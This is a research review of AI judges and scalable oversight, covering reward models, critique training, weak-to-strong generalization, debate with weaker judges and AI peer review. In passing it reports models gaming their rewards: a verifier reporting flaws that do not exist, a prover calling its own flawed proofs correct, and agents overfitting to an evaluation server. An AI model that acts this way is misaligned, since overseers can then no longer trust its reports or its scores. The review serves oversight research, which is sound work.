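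RM-R1 shows that a medium-sized judge can outperform a larger general model. Its 32-billion-parameter version, based on Qwen2.5, averaged 81.2% on the three benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o, while the 7B version averaged 73.9%. Its training began with about 9,000 explained verdicts from stronger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of its skill may come from those explanations. To test this, Chen, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the 32B model on the same explanations, then trained it to output only verdicts. It averaged 77.8%, so the explanations alone don't account for the full result.

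*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an 8B judge that learned to write and run code while judging. It beat 32B reasoning judges on one benchmark and reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score on another. Running code spares a small model calculations it would often get wrong, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the model judges unaided.

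### Which judgments improve

Judge training helps most when the verdict depends on reasoning. The 70B J1 judge's accuracy on pairs of maths answers rose from 73.1% to 86.0%, but its agreement with human preferences rose by less than half a percentage point. This may be partly because the training pairs contained no human preferences. There may also have been little room for improvement, since even DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human preferences only 68.0% of the time.

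RM-R1's gains were spread more widely. On RewardBench, training removed about 65% of the 32B model's errors on maths and code, 39% of those on safety and 34% of those on hard chat. It slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary chat, which was already near 96%. RM-R1 solves maths and coding problems itself before comparing the responses, and for chat it first writes its own criteria. Prompting for criteria or a solution added only about half a point to the average, so most of the improvement on hard chat came from the training.

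Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the link with reasoning directly by dividing the human-labelled questions into five subject areas. In areas where more questions required reasoning, imitating verdicts helped less and reinforcement learning helped more. With only five areas, the first trend could easily be chance (p is about 0.16). The areas fit the second trend much more closely, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it measures improvement over the original model or over the model that had already imitated verdicts. If it measures improvement over the model that had imitated verdicts, the two trends are partly the same finding, because areas where imitation achieved little left reinforcement learning more room to improve the model.

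### Learning to critique, then solving

None of these studies of trained judges reports whether the judges also became better solvers. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write critiques and then tested them on solving. For training data, they had GPT-4o criticise answers to 50,000 questions, mostly on maths and science. Roughly half of the answers were wrong. The table compares Qwen2.5-Math 7B after this training with copies trained to imitate answers, on six maths benchmarks.

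| What the model learned to write | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 37.8% |
| The original answers | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1% |
| Shorter critiques by GPT-4o | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques | 52.0% |

More data can't explain the advantage of training on critiques, since every copy was trained on 50,000 examples. Length explains little of it, because the shorter critiques were about as long as ordinary answers. A strong teacher clearly helped, but training on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini still worked slightly better than training on GPT-4o's own answers.

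However, a critique of a wrong answer often contains the right method, so a model that learns to write such critiques is also learning to solve problems and seeing typical mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that critiques are good training material for solving, but not that getting better at judging made the model better at solving. Wang and colleagues did not measure judging itself. When models criticised and revised their own answers at test time, accuracy fell because the critiques missed real errors and objected to correct solutions. About 20% of a sample of 50 training critiques also contained errors.

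The source of the critiques also mattered in a more recent study, *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), which compared training on a model's own critiques with training on critiques by DeepSeek-R1. Both versions first solved 23.3% of a 2024 competition's problems. After criticising and correcting their answers, the version trained on its own critiques reached 33.3% and the other reached 40.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so this gap is two problems. The model still improved when it trained only on its own critiques.

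### Solving and verifying under the same conditions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested transfer in both directions without a teacher. They trained one copy of a model to solve maths problems and another only to say whether its own answers were correct. They used an answer key to reward both copies, and kept the problems, batch size and number of training steps the same. For the verifying copy, they balanced right and wrong answers so that it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

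The table shows each copy's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, and its accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
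| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves solving, but not the other way around. However, training the 7B model to solve raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as training it to verify did. Across the three model sizes, training to solve changed judging accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, so it is too early to say that solving practice doesn't help, and larger models may well benefit more.

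The first half of the claim has more support, but the comparison doesn't show how much either kind of training improved solving. For the 1.5B model, majority-vote accuracy over repeated answers averaged 23.1% across four benchmarks before training, 23.4% after training to solve and 25.1% after training to verify. So the model trained to verify may have matched a copy that had barely improved at solving, although voting can hide improvements in single answers.

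Training a model to verify might also teach it to solve, because judges often check maths answers by solving the problem. Rewarding correct verdicts then also rewards correct solving, whereas rewarding correct answers gives the model no practice at examining a finished solution. This would explain the asymmetry without any general link between judging and solving. If this explanation is right, there should be less transfer on tasks where judges can check an answer without solving the problem.

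The copies trained to verify did seem to learn something besides solving. The 7B verifying copy used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the copy trained to solve. Chen, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions and asked the models to continue. The verifying copy recovered from the mistakes significantly more often, whereas training to solve barely helped.

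They then combined the two kinds of training in 1,000 steps. Alternating between periods of solving and verifying gave average solving scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, 0.9 to 2.5 points better than training only to solve. Mixing both tasks into every step did worse than alternating at all three sizes, and for the 7B model it was worse than training only to solve. The total number of steps was the same, so the gain from alternating doesn't come from longer training. But the gain is small enough that trusting it would require repeated runs. For the 3B model, training only to verify did just as well as alternating.

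### Does learning to solve make a better judge?

J1's results also test whether learning to solve problems improves judging. The "trained on R1's reasoning" models in the table started from the same Llama models but learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of practising verdicts. On correctness and RM-Bench, they improved roughly 75% to 85% as much as the models trained to judge. On JudgeBench they got slightly worse, possibly because their verdicts changed with the order of the responses.

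General training in reasoning therefore seems to make models better judges of correctness, which is consistent with the effect of post-training that Lu and colleagues found when models checked answers from other model families. Training on judging itself is much more data-efficient, however, since it achieved more with 22,000 pairs than reasoning training did with 800,000 examples.

Transfer seems weaker when the judge has to assess a whole argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models rewarded for correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. These rewards don't penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, so they do little to teach the model what makes a proof valid.

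They therefore trained a separate verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was one minus the difference between its score and the expert's. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that didn't exist, so they trained a second model to check the flaws it reported and multiplied the reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the model that gave these ratings had also been used to reward the analyses in training. The verifier's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before.

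Shao and colleagues then used the trained verifier to reward a model for writing proofs. At first, when this prover had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on an accurate and well-founded self-assessment. The prover now received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the highest for finding and fixing the flaw first.

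In the final procedure, the prover starts as a copy of the verifier. If the overconfident prover also started that way, training it to write proofs must have either made it worse at judging proofs or made it grade its own work more leniently. Either would be a reason to keep training a model on verification while it learns to solve problems.

The finished system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated many proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, so the result reflects heavy computation as well as training. Comparing the system with a prover trained without the self-assessment reward, but given the same verifier and computation, would show how much learning to judge improved the system's proofs.

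## Weak-to-strong experiments: judging a more capable model

The prover in *DeepSeekMath-V2* started as a copy of its verifier, so the judge was about as capable as the model it judged. Developers can't always arrange this. If they need to check their best model, or trust only an older model or a person to check it, the judge could not have produced the work itself. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more errors by stronger models, which suggests that such a judge will struggle. Dorner and colleagues' theorem also limits how many expert labels it can save.

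Researchers have studied judges weaker than the models they judge by training strong models on weak models' labels and by having strong models argue in front of a weak judge.

### Training on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to supervise large ones:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples.
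2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

They then measured how far the student got from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be 60% accurate and would recover none of the gap.

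Burns and colleagues got their best results on two-choice questions, which they made from 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics and common sense. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. They also added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

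On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. Training a chain of models, each on labels from the next smaller one, worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels.

The results were worst for reward modelling, where the model learns to predict which chatbot response people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks in which the model judges outputs, so the high figures for language benchmarks are a poor guide to how well weak supervision produces judges.

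### What the student already knows

On the language benchmarks, the supervisor answers the questions itself and the student learns from its answers. The supervisor never evaluates the student's work in any of these experiments, so the share of the performance gap recovered measures how well the student learns from faulty labels. It is little evidence of whether a weak model can recognise a strong model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also describe the supervisor's job as drawing out what the student already knows, without having to teach it anything new.

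Several of their results support this description. With five correct examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after training on correct labels, so they already had most of the knowledge they needed. Larger students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, even though the training rewarded copying them.

A student can learn the correct rule from faulty labels if the errors follow no pattern. If 60% of the labels on two-choice questions are right, for example, the student can't learn to predict which ones are wrong, so the best rule it can learn is the correct one. But real supervisors make systematic errors, which a student can learn. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes.

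*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a student can outperform its supervisor only with suitable pretraining. The argument rests on a simplified mathematical model and on reward-modelling tests at hundreds of points during training. This conclusion fits the view that the knowledge comes from the student.

Goel and colleagues attribute more of the student's gain to the supervisor. They suggest that a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70% because each model has knowledge the other lacks. If so, a developer should look for a supervisor that is accurate and whose errors differ from the student's.

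### Replications and criticisms

Researchers have found similar gains in open models. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), Qwen 7B learned a classification task from labels produced by the much smaller Pythia 1.4B. It recovered 42% or 51% of the gap, depending on whether the training included the confidence term. With labels from five weak models, it recovered 63% to 83%, depending on the method, probably because some of the weak models' errors cancelled out.

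Learning from a weak model's written solutions is harder. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that a strong model trained on all of Llama 2 7B's solutions reached 42.4% accuracy. Training only on solutions with correct final answers raised this to 54.2%, and a method that selected data without using the correct answers reached 53.7%. Deciding which weak solutions to trust is a form of judging, and doing it well seems to recover much of the accuracy lost by training on faulty solutions.

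The same paper criticises the share of the gap recovered as a measure and reports plain accuracy instead. One problem is that the share depends heavily on the supervisor's accuracy. A student that scores 70% against a ceiling of 80% has recovered 50% of the gap if its supervisor scored 60%, but only 17% if the supervisor scored 68%, even though the student is equally good in both cases.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its mathematical framework, a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the truth, because the labels are biased and collecting more of them does not remove the bias.

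Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The large models had probably seen material resembling the language tasks in pretraining, which makes the knowledge needed for those tasks easier to draw out. Future models may also be very good at predicting human errors, which would make them more likely to copy those errors than the large models were to copy a small model's.

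Anthropic's more recent *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much higher figure, 97%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days to recover that share of the performance gap between a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Two people had recovered 23% after spending a week improving four existing methods. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents could test their ideas against an evaluation server as they worked, so they may have found methods that suited this particular test. Anthropic also names overfitting to the measure as a problem for such research.

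### Debate when the judge lacks information

A weak judge can also get help from strong models. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. This is meant to help the judge because a lie should be harder to defend than to expose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

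| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 93% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Debate worked well here largely because it gave the judge relevant passages from the story that it was missing. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotes made it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to win.

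The judge's ability still mattered. GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately than GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, whether the debaters were weak or strong. GPT-3.5 became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same.

The human judges' confidence was also a more useful guide to accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's. When Khan and colleagues kept only human verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident, and sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, with more than 98% confidence both times.

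### Debate when the judge lacks skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared two ways a judge can be weaker than the debaters: having less information and having less ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine tasks. In three of them, only the debaters could see a relevant article. In the other six, which included maths, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability.

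When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But every judge, including Gemma, did best when it could read the article. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that a cheap judge with the source can beat an expensive one without it. If a judge lacks information that the developer has, the developer should provide it.

Debate helped much less when the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than without help, while debate made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. A judge may need some skill to follow the arguments, and it has little to gain if the debaters know no more than it does.

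Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but this is less impressive because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right only 50% of the time. When Kenton and colleagues considered only cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen, it was right on 84% of the text questions without an article, so a judge could reach 84% by always agreeing.

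The judges tended to agree with the adviser, whether it was right or wrong. Debate, in which a second model argued against the adviser's choice, made them much better at noticing wrong choices (a higher true negative rate), but they also rejected more correct ones (a lower true positive rate). Debate may still be worth using in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the error.

### Which abilities matter in debate

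*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, the same strong model also acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer before the judge decided. The single adviser is a fairer comparison here because no model had to argue against its own assessment of the answer.

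The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often judges checked the answer themselves in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Strong model / judge | Problems solved, strong model / judge | Gain over one adviser | Judge checked, one adviser → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
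| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain where debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss 20B solved 59% of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. This comparison is rough because puzzles and programs differ in difficulty. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

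Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The first condition is enough to explain all five results. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a perfectly careful judge had little to gain. In the other three, the judges scored within three points of the critic, which they could also have done by copying its verdicts. To show that checking matters, researchers would need to pair a good critic with a judge that doesn't check. Checking would presumably matter most with an unreliable critic, because a judge that only copies repeats the critic's errors.

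A debate between two models may not help a much weaker judge tell which one is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B as judges on very hard multiple-choice questions where two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. On average, the judges were 19.6% accurate without help and 49.2% accurate with debate, which is about what they would get by picking one of the two models' answers at random. They were 57.0% accurate when they read the two models' arguments separately.

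Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 49.2%, but the debate also narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was correct, so picking at random would have given 50%. On the hardest set of questions, both judges scored below 50% after debates between either pair of models, so the wrong side was often more convincing.

Jiang and colleagues propose that the two models should instead look for the source of their disagreement and try to agree. This raised average accuracy to 62.1%, though always trusting the better of the two models would have given 64.6%. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. This makes the judge almost irrelevant, so a shared mistake would nearly always get through. With one pair of models, the method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did about three points worse than debate for stronger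 ones, which suggests that following an argument between experts takes considerable skill.

Another useful ability is changing one's mind for good reasons. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, the human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing. A single adviser did not help them.

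Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, most other leading models hardly changed, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models already knew the right answer, so the debate had more chances to mislead them than to teach them something. The title slightly overstates the findings, since these results don't show how the models would judge questions they couldn't answer.

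Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 4% to 20%. These results may reflect how firmly each model follows its instructions more than how it weighs evidence against its own beliefs.

It is also unclear whether weak judges benefit from longer debates. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing to the gain from the critic's first message. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, found that extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker. With one more rebuttal, training with a weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge. Rebuttals may help more once models have been trained to use them.

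### General ability and skill as an overseer

Kenton and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better judges of debates. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted a curve to this relation. They measured general ability (g) by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for its skill as an overseer. The curve is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again:

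- Below a threshold g₁, the model is too weak for the task, and its overseer rating stays at a minimum.
- Between g₁ and g₂, its overseer rating is the minimum plus α · (g − g₁).
- Above g₂, the model has mastered the task, and its overseer rating stays at a maximum.

The slope α is the number of overseer points a judge gains for each point of general ability. If α is 0.5, a judge with 200 more general points gains 100 overseer points. Under the Elo formula, this would raise its chance of success against the same opponent from 50% to 64%.

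Engels and colleagues found the full three-part shape in a simple counting game, but real oversight tasks may show only part of it. Debate judges' skill rose with general ability on three sets of questions and was mostly flat on a fourth. Models' skill at inspecting code for hidden flaws also barely changed with general ability. A generally stronger judge would therefore help a developer much more on some tasks than on others.

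The flat lower part of the curve could explain why Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, though one weak model is not much evidence for a threshold. The curve also doesn't show which ability a developer should improve, because a model's general rating combines knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following with how much people like its style.

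## Expert work without an answer key

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could check a judge's verdict against a known answer. A research plan or a peer review has no such answer, so researchers usually rely on expert opinion instead. Experts often disagree, so a judge's score depends partly on which ones supplied the labels.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

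The first round of scores was a poor standard because, before the discussions, researchers who preferred one of two proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that researchers from outside the discussion agreed with the labels 77% of the time.

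The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%, and Fable 5 scored highest. A judge that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 points, so Fable 5 was only about two standard errors above chance. All the others were within the range that guessing would produce. If 19 judges had preferences unrelated to the experts' and to one another's, we would expect the best to score about 60% by luck. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than 5 points because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

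Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. When it scored one proposal at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both settings. But both tests used the same pairs, so a lucky match with the labels could have raised both scores.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more convincing, at 17 points or about 2.5 standard errors. Still, the researchers' 77% is imprecise. Baig and colleagues dropped some pairs to limit how often any proposal appeared, and the estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped. The 77% also covers only pairs that one researcher found clear. Researchers agreed much less on the rest, so it overstates how well they would do on an ordinary pair of proposals.

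The test was probably harder for models in one respect, because Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals per question and its own ratings helped cut these to three. This filtering would have removed many of the differences that a model notices easily. JudgeBench may have been unusually hard for GPT-4o for a similar reason. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search.

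Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite a rubric instruction to focus on the quality of the idea. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the model judged about three more of them correctly.

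### Doing research and judging it

Models seem to be much better at some parts of research than at choosing between proposals. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power (efficiency ratio 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

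The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show that skill at generation has separated from skill at evaluation. Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5. A model designing experiments also gets feedback from each result, while a model comparing proposals has to predict what other people will think of them. Running the same models on both benchmarks would show whether those that design better experiments are also better judges.

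Another option is to check models' judgments against later outcomes instead of expert opinion. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict from summaries which papers would gain citations fastest. Leading models were bad at this in 2025, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of good research. A paper can gain citations quickly because its topic is popular.

### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

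Studies often compare a judge with the level of agreement among experts, as if no judge could do better. This is a useful comparison, but it is not a strict limit. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% implies a q of about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match one expert's labels 87% of the time, ten points above the supposed ceiling of 77%. A judge that matched the labels 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time, because the expert would be wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed.

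The calculation fails if experts make the same mistakes. If they all overrate proposals on a fashionable topic, they will agree with one another more than they agree with the truth, and a perfect judge could score below 77%. We can't determine from the agreement rate or the model's score whether the experts share mistakes.

Some disagreements between researchers may have no right answer. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. More careful reading could fix these. Another 23% came from different expectations that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. But 21% came from researchers valuing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. If a judge takes the other side in such a case, the benchmark counts a difference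 of opinion as an error.

### Reviewing research papers

Peer review offers much more data, since conferences keep several human reviews of each paper. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as another human's did. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best, ahead of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the test. This is some evidence against choosing a model as a reviewer by its general reputation.

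Combining models helped much less than combining people. All eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. If n reviewers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent reviewers

If ρ is 0.3, eight models are equivalent to about 2.6 independent reviewers, and no number of models would be equivalent to more than 3.3. The 0.3 is illustrative, and human reviewers' errors are also somewhat correlated, but the formula shows why adding a ninth or tenth model would help little. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse panel and instructions that discouraged conformity, and none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

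Even when pooled, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This measure doesn't count valid problems that only the models found. Human reviewers also raise different points, so any new human panel would miss some of these weaknesses too.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). The researchers also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had used them to make their decisions. So it shows that AI reviews lead to different decisions, but not that those decisions are worse.

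A high agreement score can also come from giving safe, middling scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 504 papers, measuring agreement as one minus the average distance from the mean human score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, above a human reviewer (0.835), GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791). However, a judge could do well on this measure by giving every paper the average score, while a thoughtful reviewer with strong opinions would lose points. The study also reports that Claude's scores predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.71, which is more informative because a judge that gave every paper the same score would get only 0.5.

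Models and people also look for problems in different places. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) examined 2,000 papers and found that recent GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models' appendix criticisms were often about technical details with little bearing on the main contribution. Some of this difference may be thoroughness, since few people read an appendix closely. But it could help explain how a model can list many criticisms and still miss the ones that people consider important.

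Authors whose papers received AI reviews have made similar complaints. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Heng Li, 2026) describes a survey of authors at the AAAI-26 conference, which gave about 23,000 papers an AI review. They preferred the AI reviews to the human ones in most categories, but said the AI reviews' main faults were weak big-picture judgment, nitpicking and verbosity.

King and Worthington (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reporting that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Li objects that one of those measures used ChatGPT to compare human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus, and that models may rate reviews more highly when they resemble their own. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, but Li doubts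 that editors who had not studied the papers closely could assess a review's scientific depth.

Two earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite also conflict. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*. Two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI, and they preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The two studies used different models and standards, so both results may be correct.

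### Professional graders and detailed criteria

In medicine, a model can give the same rating as the experts without noticing the same problems. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models and specialists assess papers on microbes and cancer. Most of the models' ratings matched the experts' consensus or were one level away. But a human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results, and GPT-5 found only one of them, along with three that the evaluator had missed. Scoring GPT-5 against the evaluator's list would credit it with 25% of the errors, although it found as many as the evaluator did.

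Other tests of model reviewers are less encouraging. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that the models failed to detect verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. Providing the figures raised the scores slightly and made the models worse at detecting errors.

Judges agree much more closely when they have something definite to check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in papers and had a panel of three models decide whether each review had found them. The judges had a record of the planted errors, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A similar panel had no key when judging whether criticisms of papers without planted errors were valid, and its verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. These figures measure agreement between models, so even the high ones don't prove that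 the verdicts were right.

Experts still disagree when a judgment is split into parts. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 criticisms from reviews of seven papers on whether each was sound, how directly it challenged the paper's claims and how serious it was. The model agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another (0.624 versus 0.597), but with only seven papers, the difference means little.

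TASTE more directly compares an unguided overall judgment with one guided by detailed criteria. Baig and colleagues tested five models with and without the rubric the researchers had used, and with and without examples of the researchers' preferences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
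| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

All five models did better with the rubric, by about seven points on average. Most of the individual gains are too small to trust, but their consistency suggests that the models struggled partly because they didn't know what the researchers valued. For instance, the rubric penalised proposals that repeated published work but not ones that chose the wrong dataset. The models still had to give one overall preference, so the experiment doesn't show whether a checklist of separate yes-or-no items would work better.

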